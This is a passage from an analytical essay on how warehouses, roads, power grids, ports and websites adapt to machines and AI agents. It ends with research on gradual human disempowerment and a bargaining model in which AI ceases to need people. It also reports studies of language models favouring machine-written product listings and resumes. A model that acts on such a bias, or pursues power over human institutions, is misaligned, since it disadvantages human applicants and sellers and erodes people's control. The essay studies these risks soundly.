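Robots could reduce strain further if they took over the most awkward movements. Amazon's Vulcan handles items near the floor and on high shelves, which workers would otherwise have to bend or climb a ladder to reach. Other robots now work outside the human-free areas. Proteus moves heavy carts alongside employees, so it needs less of an envelope than the shelf-carrying robots do. Employees who share a floor with robots may still not control the pace of work. Kowalski (2025) notes in *Unfulfilled* that critics expect such collaborative robots to reduce workers' autonomy and give managers more intrusive means of control.

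Customers may benefit too. Amazon's chief robotics technologist told Fortune (2019) that efficiency gains allow the company to pass on lower costs. If so, shoppers can buy slightly more for the same money, while workers may have more repetitive jobs. Adding these effects together would hide that one group benefits while another may be worse off.

### Roads and rules for driverless cars

Driverless cars could have required a much larger envelope. Robbins described a complete envelope in which all cars were driverless, signs and lane markings transmitted signals, and pedestrians and cyclists could not use the road. The cars could not leave the equipped area. People who could not afford a driverless car would have to use the remaining roads, which might deteriorate as governments spent more on the new ones.

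Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers on ordinary streets in several American cities, among pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Detailed maps and better sensors provide much of the information that transmitting signs would have supplied. This is evidence against the assumption that driverless cars would succeed only after people rebuilt the roads, although companies still choose where to operate and avoid conditions their cars handle badly.

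Some recent rules require the cars to adapt instead. Starting in July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 lets police issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic rules. It also requires companies to direct their cars away from an area when emergency officials tell them to. The law is nearly the reverse of the jaywalking campaigns because it restricts the new machine and its operator rather than the people already using the street.

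Driverless taxis can affect people even where roads have not been changed to accommodate the cars. They can let a blind person make trips independently, and they may take work from taxi drivers.

Larger changes may come later. Lee (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Global Institute co-head*, suggests that driverless cars could manage with narrower roads and less parking, which would free space for sidewalks and bike lanes. Changes made for machines would then help pedestrians too, unless cities used the land for more traffic lanes. Lee also describes workers cutting openings in the walls of a Dallas-area Walmart so that employees can load delivery drones directly from the sales floor. Shoppers can still use the doors, though people living under the flight paths might object to the noise.

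### Data centres and the power grid

People can also lose options because of a machine they never encounter. A data centre is a building full of computers that store data or run software, including AI models. Few people enter one, but it shares a power grid with everyone nearby. Data centres used about 4.4% of the electricity in the United States in 2023, and a far larger share in places such as northern Virginia, where companies have clustered them.

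A data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose 10,000 homes share $10 million a year in grid costs, or $1,000 each, and a new data centre pays $4 million a year toward these costs. Each home's share falls to $800 if connecting the data centre adds $2 million a year in new costs, but rises to $1,200 if it adds $6 million. The effect on bills therefore depends largely on whether the grid has spare capacity and how regulators divide the cost of new equipment.

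PJM, which runs a grid serving about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand is highest, and customers eventually bear the cost. The price for the year beginning in June 2025 was $269.92 per megawatt per day, up from $28.92 the year before. PJM's independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to that auction's cost, more than 60% of the total. That is about $139 for each person the grid serves, although businesses pay part of it. Power plant closures and stricter rules for counting how much plants can reliably supply also pushed up the price.

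The relationship does not hold everywhere. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown most since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. This is what one would expect from the example above in places where new customers share the cost of existing equipment. The finding is weaker evidence about places where demand has since outgrown supply.

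Grid connections can also run short. In 2022, the Greater London Authority warned developers in three west London boroughs that major new housing might have to wait until 2035 for a connection, partly because data centres had reserved so much capacity. Network operators later found ways to connect some smaller developments sooner. The shortage meant that even builders with land and planning permission might have to wait to connect new homes, which left people looking for a home with fewer to choose from.

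A data centre also occupies land that could have held homes or farms, and it provides few jobs once built. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical centre employed about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 afterwards. Local governments can still collect enough tax from data centres to pay for schools or reduce other taxes. The people who use the computing are the largest group of beneficiaries, but they may live on another continent. Their gains do not lower a Virginia household's electricity bill unless the data centre's owner pays for the grid the centre needs.

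### Cheaper goods from rebuilt ports

The shipping container is a strong example of accommodation that benefited many people. Before containers, gangs of dockworkers loaded sacks, barrels and crates by hand. Standard steel containers have the same shape and corner fittings, so a crane can grip each one the same way. Ports built large paved yards and tall cranes to handle them, and in some terminals automated vehicles now move the containers through areas closed to people.

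In 1956, loading loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship cost about $5.83 a ton. Loading the *Ideal X*, an early container ship, for its first voyage from Newark to Houston that year cost about 16 cents a ton. As shipping became cheaper and more reliable, shoppers could buy goods from much farther away, and factories could sell to distant customers without being close to a port.

Dockworkers lost much of their work. In New York, shipping moved from the crowded piers of Manhattan and Brooklyn to New Jersey, where there was room for container yards, and the businesses that served the old piers lost their customers. Factory workers could buy cheaper goods but faced more competition from abroad. Workers in exporting countries gained jobs.

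Some of those who lost work received compensation. Under a 1960 agreement, employers on the American West Coast gained more freedom to use machines in return for paying about $29 million into a fund for dockworkers. The money supported early retirement and protected the incomes of registered workers. Their union won these terms because employers needed its cooperation to introduce the machines. Unregistered casual workers, who had loaded the same ships, had much less protection.

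## Websites and online markets adapting to AI agents

Changing a website requires no physical construction, so its owner can accommodate machines far more cheaply than the owner of a port or warehouse can. The owner can also add a separate interface for agents, which need not make the site worse for people because the page they see can stay the same. Changing a page that people and agents both read is more likely to make it worse for people, since what helps one kind of reader may hinder the other.

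### Why a page built for people is costly for an agent

A shopping page uses layout, colour and pictures to guide a person's eye. An agent built on a language model usually has two ways to use the page. It can take a screenshot, find the right button, click it and take another screenshot to see what happened. Or it can read the page's HTML code, in which the price may be buried among menus, styling and tracking scripts.

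Language models process text in short chunks called tokens, and whoever runs the agent pays for each one. Suppose a product page contains 20,000 tokens of code, of which 1,000 describe the product. An agent that compares 20 products has to read 400,000 tokens to find the 20,000 it needs.

*The Web Was Built for Us. The Machines Want Their Own* (Beyatte, 2026) describes agents wasting computation in this way. It profiles Pilot Protocol, an open-source network built for agents, which had 250,000 agents before its public launch. DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか* reports that an executive of the internet company Cloudflare likewise argued in August 2026 that a web designed for people suits agents badly. Pilot Protocol and Cloudflare both offer alternatives, so they have an interest in the argument, but agents do waste computation on a web designed for people.

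The need for websites to adapt to AI agents may not last, because agents can already book and buy through ordinary pages, and better models will find this easier. Owners who want agents' business still have a reason to adapt, since an agent that finds one shop slow or confusing can go to another.

### Separate routes for agents

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, is the best-known alternative to the web page. A company that uses it runs a server that gives agents a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. An airline might list a tool for finding flights that takes two airports and a date. The agent's model picks the tool and fills in the inputs, and the server returns flights and prices as structured data. The agent never opens the airline's home page, so a redesign of that page doesn't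 affect it.

Some sites offer a text version of each page, usually in Markdown, a format that marks headings and links with a few plain characters. A site can also post a file called llms.txt that lists its most useful pages for language models, though agents don't have to read it.

A person who gives an agent a card number to buy something has to trust it not to overspend or leak the number. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released in September 2025, the agent can instead give a shop a credential that works only at that shop and up to a set amount. Shops also need to tell a customer's agent from a thief's. The company that runs an agent can help by signing each request with a secret key, so that the website can check the signature against a public one. The signature proves who runs the agent, but not that the customer approved the purchase.

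All of these changes accommodate AI agents, and most add a new way to use a site without removing an existing one, much as a wireless link lets robots call an elevator while the buttons still work.

### How much web traffic comes from agents

Cloudflare, which handles requests for millions of websites, reported in August 2026 that about 60% of requests for HTML pages came from bots (automated programs of any kind) and that traffic from AI agents had grown by about 1,700% in a year, according to DeveloperZine. Fortune (2026) reported that the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security counted growth of 7,851% in traffic from agents that take actions such as clicking links and filling out forms. The first figure is an 18-fold increase and the second is nearly 80-fold, so the two firms are probably counting different things. Growth rates this high also usually mean that there was very little traffic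 to begin with.

Many bots don't act for a customer. In June 2026, when bots made 57.4% of requests, PPC Land put training crawlers, which collect text for training models, at 50.6% of the total and search crawlers at 10.7%. These shares total more than 57.4%, so they must be shares of some part of the bot traffic, not of all requests. HUMAN Security put training crawlers at 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. Training crawlers copy pages but don't choose products or suppliers, so they give sellers less reason to adapt.

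Bots' majority of web requests may not be new either. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* divided requests for HTML among people, AI bots, Google's main crawler and other bots. According to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025), non-AI bots made half of the requests in 2025, about seven points more than people did, while AI bots averaged 4.2% and Google's crawler 4.5%. People's share was therefore about 43%, close to the 42.6% of June 2026. Unless Cloudflare has changed how it counts, AI agents did little to create the majority. Requests are also a poor measure of influence, because an agent may open 30 pages to answer a question for which a person would open three.

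### Measuring what a machine can use

Agent traffic gives sellers a reason to adapt, but it isn't evidence that they have. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) looked for signs of adaptation on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. Etsy was the first marketplace whose goods people could buy inside ChatGPT.

In behavioural economics, a nudge is a change in how choices are presented that shifts what people do without removing options or altering incentives. Putting healthy food at eye level is one example. Frey and Ethayarajh define a mecha-nudge as a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without making the decision materially harder for people. Sellers may create one by accident, for instance by copying a successful rival's wording. Because the definition covers both agents and people, showing that mecha-nudges exist requires measuring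 the effect on each separately.

Both measurements use a relative of mutual information that counts only what a particular kind of reader can extract. Encrypting an English sentence doesn't change how much information it contains about its French translation, but a translator without the key can no longer use that information. For a text *X*, a decision *Y* and a class of readers *V*, usable information is

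I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the average surprise of the best predictor in the class without access to the text, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the actual decision. H_V(Y|X) is the average surprise of the best predictor with access to the text. When the readers are language models, the difference between the two is machine-usable information.

Suppose an agent selects half of a set of listings. Without the text, a model predicting its choices can do no better than give each outcome a probability of 50%, so its surprise is 1 bit. If the model reads a listing and then gives 90% to the agent's actual decision, its surprise is only 0.15 bits, so the listing has supplied 0.85 bits. If it gives the actual decision only 30%, the listing scores −0.74 bits. The average over all listings can be at most 1 bit.

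A higher average means the text makes the agent's decisions easier to predict, not that the agent is more likely to buy. The word "junk," for example, tended to raise a listing's score because it made a rejection easier to predict.

### What changed in Etsy's listings

Frey and Ethayarajh started with over six million listings, about 1.06 million of them from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. They drew roughly 500,000 from each side of that date and had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, select or reject each one based on its title and description. They had instructed it to select only exceptional items, so they then discarded listings until selections and rejections were equal in number. For each period, they trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, to predict these decisions, one with the text and one without. They tested the copies on about 20,000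 listings kept out of training.

The older listings contained 0.645 bits of machine-usable information and the newer ones 0.788. This rise of 0.143 bits was about 40% of the 0.355 possible under the 1-bit ceiling. The researchers also estimated the change for each half-year relative to July–September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

| Listings created in | Change in bits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
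| First half of 2022 | 0.007 | −0.035 to 0.049 |
| First half of 2023 | 0.110 | 0.066 to 0.154 |
| Second half of 2023 | 0.076 | 0.027 to 0.124 |
| First half of 2024 | 0.054 | 0.010 to 0.098 |
| Second half of 2024 | 0.088 | 0.041 to 0.135 |
| First half of 2025 | 0.120 | 0.078 to 0.162 |

ChatGPT Search, which can look at live listings, came out in October 2024. Earlier versions of ChatGPT relied on old training data, so sellers gained little by adapting to them. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers may have tried adapting, seen no benefit, and cut back until ChatGPT Search arrived. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because most of the second half of 2024 came before the release, and the jump in early 2023 came when sellers could have gained little by adapting.

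Several checks count against simpler explanations for the rise in scores. If newer listings scored higher because AI wrote them, having AI rewrite older ones should raise their scores too. But when GPT-5-mini rewrote listings from before ChatGPT, with instructions to increase sales while staying truthful, their average score rose by only 0.019 bits. A commercial detector also classified fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly AI-written. Scores for prescription drug labels, whose wording follows government templates, changed by only 0.003 bits, which suggests that neither a general trend nor the method itself caused the rise.

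The Etsy result also held when the prompt and model changed, and it was still 0.117 bits after controls for price, reviews, ratings and discounts. When a Google model made the decisions, the rise was 0.29 bits for clothing and 0.25 for electronics, but close to zero for art and books, where buyers may dislike signs of AI.

These checks do less to rule out differences in how the listings were collected or in what was for sale. The data company supplied the older and newer listings as two sets, and the researchers divided them at exactly the date of ChatGPT's release. In the study's summary statistics, no older listing has more than 56 reviews while one newer listing has 14,068, although the older ones have had longer to collect them. Differences between the sets could therefore explain part of the jump in early 2023, but they less easily explain the later fall and second rise, which both happened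 within the newer set.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have selected a smaller share of the newer listings. If it rejected most listings, as the instructions were meant to ensure, the sizes of the balanced samples imply that it selected about 15% of the older listings and under 5% of the newer ones. Listings that pass a stricter filter may be easier to tell apart from the rest, whatever their sellers wrote.

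### Whether Etsy's buyers and sellers lost anything

To measure this in humans, Frey and Ethayarajh surveyed 689 people and kept the 525 who used the probability scale consistently. Each participant looked at ten older and ten newer listings and decided whether each one appealed to them. They then estimated the chance that someone else could correctly guess their decision from the listing and a few facts about them, such as their country. Newer listings contained 0.015 bits less human-usable information than older ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.044 to 0.014. This interval includes zero, so the survey found no measurable harm to people over a period in which the machine figure clearly rose.

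Etsy's business figures are consistent with this. Between 2020 and 2025, annual spending per active buyer stayed between about $117 and $136, and repeat buyers stayed at 47–49% of active buyers.

However, a change of 0.015 bits, though small beside the machine figure, can be sizeable relative to the information people got from a listing. People liked about 36% of the listings in both periods, which gives each choice an entropy of 0.94 bits. The respondents' estimates imply that 0.89 bits of uncertainty remained after they read an older listing, so by this measure the listing supplied only about 0.05 bits. A loss of 0.015 bits would be more than a quarter of that, and a loss at the bottom of the interval would be most of it. People may be bad at judging how predictable they are, which would make the 0.05-bit estimate too low, but it would also make the survey a weak test of whether any information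 was lost.

The survey would also miss buyers who were misled by a description or took longer to find a suitable lamp, and it leaves out sellers, some of whom may have lost sales. Among newer listings that the agent would select, each additional bit of machine-usable information was associated with 15.5% more reviews, a rough proxy for sales, after controls for the seller and the listing's age. The estimate is uncertain, and a typical listing could gain far less than one bit. But if agents explain the pattern, sellers who don't adapt are losing customers to those who do.

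The study therefore offers some support for a version of premise 2 in which people make the changes, because human-written text now matches machines' decisions more closely. It gives little support to premise 4. Since the data are observational, they can't show that agents caused the change or that sellers intended it. A marketplace could test whether agents were the cause by hiding a random selection of new listings from them for a year and telling the sellers it had done so. If those sellers' later listings became harder for machines to use than everyone else's, agents would be the likely cause. The marketplace could also compare returns and complaints between the two groups.

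### Models that favour machine-written text

Sellers would have a more direct reason to adapt if models tended to choose items with descriptions written by other models. The Etsy rewriting test doesn't show whether they do, because AI-written text could make an agent more likely to select an item without making its decisions easier to predict.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models prefer machine-written descriptions, using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each item, they paired a description written by a person with one written by a language model. The same model or a different one then recommended one of the two, seeing each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. Research assistants also chose from the same pairs, without knowing which descriptions were machine-written. The table shows how often each group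 chose the machine-written version.

| Item | Written by GPT-4: models | Written by GPT-4: people | Written by GPT-3.5: models | Written by GPT-3.5: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

People and models differed most on products, where people preferred the human-written descriptions and models preferred the machine-written ones. Only 13 people took part, and six judged each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. The models wrote their film summaries from the title and year alone, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style. The models are also several generations old.

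Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the models might be responding to style rather than authorship, and that machine-written text might really be better. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that they had defined the bias as how much more strongly models prefer machine-written text than people do, which already accounts for any quality that people can also see. They accepted that style could be the cause, but argued that it is a poor guide to whether a product is good. Under either explanation, sellers can lose sales by writing their own text.

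### The same preference in hiring

More is at stake when the text is a job application. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 resumes that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Language models wrote a new opening summary for each resume and left the rest unchanged. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

After controls for length, tone and other writing features, the larger models' self-preference ranged from 67% to 82%. This figure is the difference between how often a model picks its own version and how often it picks the human one. GPT-4o, at 82%, picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The preference remained, though usually weaker, when the models only polished the human summaries. In a smaller test, three models still consistently chose their own versions even when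 human judges preferred the human-written ones.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each of five candidates had two resumes, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the screening model, and the model picked four of the ten. Resumes with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Real candidates also differ in experience, so the writing would affect real shortlists less.

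Models preferred their own text to another model's much less strongly than they preferred it to human writing. GPT-4o favoured summaries by DeepSeek-V3 over its own. When the researchers used human judgements of quality as the benchmark, no model significantly preferred its own work to another model's. The bias against human-written resumes therefore looks more like a preference for a style that models share than a preference for the model's own writing.

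Other researchers question how well such tests measure a model's preference for its own work, since a model should choose its own text when that text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by comparing a model's scores for its own answers with separate judgements of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may also favour its own wrong answer just because the question is too hard for it, so the paper tests whether the model favours its own wrong answers more than wrong answers from an equally capable model.

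In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score selections instead of written text, to remove prose from the comparison. The models' self-preference disappeared when they didn't know who had made a selection. Scores rose when a label attributed the selection to the model itself and fell when a label attributed it to another source, whether or not the label was true. An employer who hides authorship would remove the effect of labels, but a model could still see the style of the prose.

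Xu and colleagues found that telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the resume reduced the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Meta's Llama 3.3. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it further, to 30% and 23%. But much of the improvement from voting could come from randomness, since two extra voters who tossed coins would halve the bias, to about 41% for GPT-4o, while making the shortlist more random.

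Applicants can protect themselves by having AI write their summaries too. Laurito and colleagues call the price of this help a "gate tax," which falls hardest on people who can't afford the best models. Even where the help is free, people who prefer to write their own applications can no longer do so on equal terms. This is better evidence for premise 4 than the Etsy study, because the style that does well with machines puts human writers at a disadvantage. But the evidence comes from experiments, so it doesn't show how many real applicants have lost interviews this way.

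### Screen readers, bot checks and closed routes

Blind people and AI agents have some of the same trouble with websites. A screen reader, which is software that reads a page aloud, relies on labels, headings and image descriptions in the page's code because it can't tell what a button does from its colour or position. Browsers assemble these into an outline called the accessibility tree, and many agents read the same outline because it is shorter than the full code. OpenAI has advised website owners to add the labels that screen readers use so that its browser agent can understand their pages, which also makes those pages easier for blind people to use.

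This benefit depends on agents using the page itself. An owner who gives them a tool interface can leave every button unlabelled. Owners could also fill the labels and image descriptions with sales copy for agents, and a screen reader would read it aloud. A blind person could ask an agent to use the tool interface, which might be easier than using any web page. But they would have to trust the agent to report the options and prices correctly.

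Attempts to keep bots out can also make a site worse for people. A puzzle that asks visitors to pick out the traffic lights in a photograph excludes anyone who can't see it. As agents get better at such puzzles, site owners have to use harder ones or ask for proof of identity. Some companies have gone to court to keep agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

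AI crawlers can also reduce a site's income. According to TechRadar, website owners complain that the crawlers take their content without sending readers back. A publisher that depends on advertising then has to serve more requests with less revenue, and may put its articles behind a paywall or close.

There is much less evidence that website owners are abandoning pages designed for people because agents have a better way to use their sites. Frey and Ethayarajh give the hypothetical example of a shop that replaces its modern page with plain text, which agents can read more easily but people may like less. They also warn that owners may put agents first as agents account for more online activity.

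Cost could lead owners to close websites made for people, even if they have nothing against human visitors. Suppose a travel company spends $50,000 a year on a website that brings in 1,000 bookings, each worth $60 in profit. The site earns $60,000, so it is worth keeping. If three-quarters of the customers switch to booking through agents that use a tool interface, the site earns only $15,000, and the company has a reason to close it even though 250 people still book there. British banks similarly closed thousands of branches after most of their customers had moved online. The European Union's accessibility rules, which have applied to many online shops since June 2025, require a shop's website to work for disabled people, but they don't require a company to keep a website.

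## Whether changed environments lead to more AI and less human influence

If a travel company closes its website because most customers book through AI agents, the remaining customers have a reason to use agents too. Premise 5 is that this kind of feedback is common, so each change brings in more AI and leaves people with less influence. Niche construction, in which organisms such as beavers and worms change their surroundings and pass them on to their descendants, is a natural model for this process. The model is imperfect because firms decide which AI systems to keep, whereas worms don't decide which worms reproduce.

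### How far the biology carries over

Likavčan (2026) argues in *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* that niche construction theory does not require the builder to be alive. Ecological inheritance depends on how the changed environment is organised, not on what its builders were made of. An ant following a scent trail and a coding agent following notes from an earlier session both act on marks a predecessor left.

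| Term | Beavers | AI systems | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructor | The beaver | Sometimes an agent, more often a person accommodating it | The builder may not be the one the change suits |
| Modification | A dam | An elevator link, a tool interface, an instruction file | People can often undo it cheaply |
| Inheritance | Offspring live in the pond | Later models use the same interface | Rival companies' models inherit it too |
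| Selection | Some beavers leave more offspring | Firms and users choose which systems to buy, copy or retire | The choosers can look ahead |
| Who benefits | Mostly the builder's family | Site owners, AI companies and their customers | Payment can reward a builder who shares |

The comparison is weakest on selection. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) describes developers' choices among AI systems as closer to domestication than to natural selection. A farmer can stop breeding from an aggressive bull before it injures anyone, and a company can foresee that a new interface will leave some customers unable to use its service, or restore the old interface if that happens.

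Foresight helps less when nobody is responsible for the overall result. Each site owner may correctly predict that an agent interface will raise sales, but no owner decides whether the web as a whole still suits people.

The biological models also suggest that builders need to monopolise what they build, and AI companies have not done so. OpenAI and Google both adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol within about six months of its release, so their models could use the same interfaces. Building continues anyway because site owners pay for most of the interfaces, hoping to gain customers. These shared interfaces favour AI agents as a class. Where tool interfaces are common, models that use tools well are worth more, so developers train for that skill, which gives site owners another reason to add interfaces. This supports the first half of premise 5, but a web with more agents is not necessarily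 worse for people.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

Economists have a simpler account of why an early lead can last. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur considered two technologies that each become more valuable as more people adopt them. Suppose buyers arrive in random order, half preferring A by 5 points and half preferring B by 5 points, and each purchase of a technology adds 1 point to its value for later buyers. At first, all buyers pick their favourite. But if chance puts A six buyers ahead, even those who prefer B get more from A. Everyone then buys A, so its lead keeps growing.

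Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gave the typewriter keyboard as a real case. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy experiments in which switching to the rival Dvorak layout saved enough time to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's tests were poorly controlled and that August Dvorak, who held the patent, had probably taken part in them. In a 1956 government test, typists gained more from further practice on QWERTY than from retraining on Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a rival standard were much better, someone could profit by helping people switch, for instance by paying for their training. A standard's persistence is therefore weak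 evidence that it is a bad one.

Their argument predicts that if online shops neglect human visitors, a competitor will win those visitors with a better page. That is plausible because opening another online shop is easy and the neglected customers have money to spend. The argument works less well for places that people cannot duplicate, such as city streets, where no company could sell pedestrians the street they had before cars.

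A standard can also change if enough people switch together. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses railways to show how single political events can settle a standard. The United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory hastened the spread of one of them. Many Southern lines kept a wider gauge until 1886, when their owners agreed to switch and workers moved the rails on about 11,500 miles of track in roughly two days. A company that switched alone would have cut itself off from neighbouring lines.

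### When the loop settles and when it runs away

Whether losses compound depends on how strongly owners and users respond to each other. Suppose a shop divides a fixed web budget between a page for people and an interface for agents, in proportion to last year's sales through each. Agents bring in 20% of sales, so their interface gets 20% of the budget. Then agents improve and their share of sales rises to 30%, so the owner moves another 10% of the budget to their interface. The human page gets worse, and some of its users switch to agents, so the owner moves more money the next year.

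Let *g* be the owner's response multiplied by the customers' response. The owner's response is how many percentage points of the budget the owner moves for each point of sales, which is 1 here. The customers' response is how many points of sales move for each point of the budget, so here it equals *g*. The table shows agents' share of sales if customers respond weakly (*g* = 0.5) or strongly (*g* = 1.2).

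| Year | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before agents improve | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 35% | 42% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 56.4% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 39.4% | 94.4% |
| Eventually | 40% | 100% |

If *g* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total shift is

first shift ÷ (1 − *g*)

With *g* at 0.5, this is 10 ÷ 0.5, or 20 points. If *g* is 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink, and the process continues until the human page has no budget.

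Even the loop that settles leaves some people worse off. The first 10 points of sales moved to agents because agents had improved, which may have been good for those customers. The next 10 moved because the human page had gotten worse, and the people who still use that page are left with 60% of the budget behind it instead of 80%. Counting agent users would not show which customers moved for which reason.

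Real responses would not stay constant. Customers might respond weakly to the owner's first cuts, which might remove features that nobody used, and to the last cuts, when the remaining human customers might be people who cannot use an agent at all. On the other hand, a website has fixed costs, and an owner who has trimmed it for years may suddenly close it. The budget might also grow if agents bring in new business. The owner can then pay for their interface without taking money from the human page, in which case *g* is zero. The Etsy survey found no measurable loss for people as listings became easier for machines to use, so it gives no sign of a runaway loop there.

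Cash in Sweden is a closer match. According to the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, the share of people who had paid for their most recent purchase in cash fell from 39% in 2010 to 9% in 2020. As customers carried less cash, shops had less reason to accept it and banks to handle it, which made cash less useful to everyone else. Much of the fall reflects a real preference for cards and phones, so it doesn't show that *g* exceeded 1. But people who relied on cash lost places to spend it because other people had changed their habits. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* describes this asymmetry, in which changes to the wider system always affect the individual but changes to one person's surroundings may never affect the wider system.

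### Gradual disempowerment

The same reasoning can apply to whole institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a conference paper, that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They call this gradual disempowerment.

The argument is that institutions such as governments and companies serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, since a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers. A government that mistreats its people too badly risks losing the labour and revenue that keep it running. If AI can do this work more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to use it, and they have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. Deliberate influence also weakens,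 because workers who have been replaced can't put pressure on an employer by striking. The loss of human influence in one area then spreads to others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the laws that constrain them.

Kulveit's later essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* states the central assumption that civilisation serves human interests mostly because humans are useful to it. This is hard to test because no large society has ever done without human labour. Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since they can raise money without taxing their citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

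Mohseni turns the argument about dependence into a bargaining model. People and an AI population divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI could produce a fraction θ of its full output without human help. People need a share *x*ₕ of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and a share *x̄* to keep supplying their labour and institutions. If the AI gives no weight to human welfare, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other is possible only if

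θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ)

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, people then need a quarter of the resources to match their old standard of living. If *x̄* is below a quarter and the AI could produce 60% of its output alone, human help is worth up to 40% of the resources to it, so a bargain could leave people better off than before. If it could produce 80% alone, human help is worth at most 20%, which is less than people need, so no such bargain exists. The AI's total capability is not part of this condition. A very capable system that still needed people could leave them better off, while a less capable one that didn't need them might not.

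Even if people can bargain with AI, they may get a bad deal, because an AI with enough bargaining power would give them only what kept them working. Mohseni also shows that being depended on does not protect suppliers who can undercut each other. This fits what happened on the West Coast docks, where the union's registered members won compensation and casual workers got much less. But the model assumes rather than shows that AI will come to depend less on people.

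### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The economic part of the argument has drawn the most direct challenge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people own the companies, land and computers. If wages disappear, income goes to these owners, who can have AI invest it for them. Governments could tax the rest. The essay therefore argues that the likely danger is a concentration of power among a few people, which it considers serious, rather than the disempowerment of everyone. It guesses that everyone being disempowered even though developers have solved the technical problem of making AI do what people want is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

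Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Unlike a worker, someone who lives entirely on investments has no wages to fall back on if they lose their savings. Formal ownership may also bring little control, just as the British tax authority collects money in the king's name that the king cannot spend. That comparison is imperfect too, because English kings knew they were losing their powers and fought a civil war over them.

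Much of this dispute is about whether to consider humanity as a whole or individual people. If all income goes to capital and people own all of it, humanity's share remains 100%, but a family with no savings gets nothing. It may matter little to that family whether the owners are people or machines. Premise 5, that people lose influence, could be true of most people even if a few gained a great deal.

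Another objection is that people can keep political power without being economically useful. The blog post *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* considers retired baby boomers, who have no jobs but a great deal of political power. Their influence has outlasted their working lives, but they live among workers who expect to retire and so have a reason to protect pensions. Nobody knows whether people would keep such influence if there were no workers.

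*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions currently serve people well enough for people to notice problems and correct them. If institutions serve people less well than that, some of what looks like future decline may already have happened, and remedies that rely on existing institutions may not work.

People may also resist. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but omit the feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Institutions also differ between countries, so Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and in different ways, not to disempower people everywhere at once.

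Such resistance is a good reason to doubt any forecast that human influence will decline smoothly. But the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the writers had leverage because studios needed scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people lose that leverage as AI replaces them, so resistance would work best early, when the harm is still hard to see.

### Whether people could take control back

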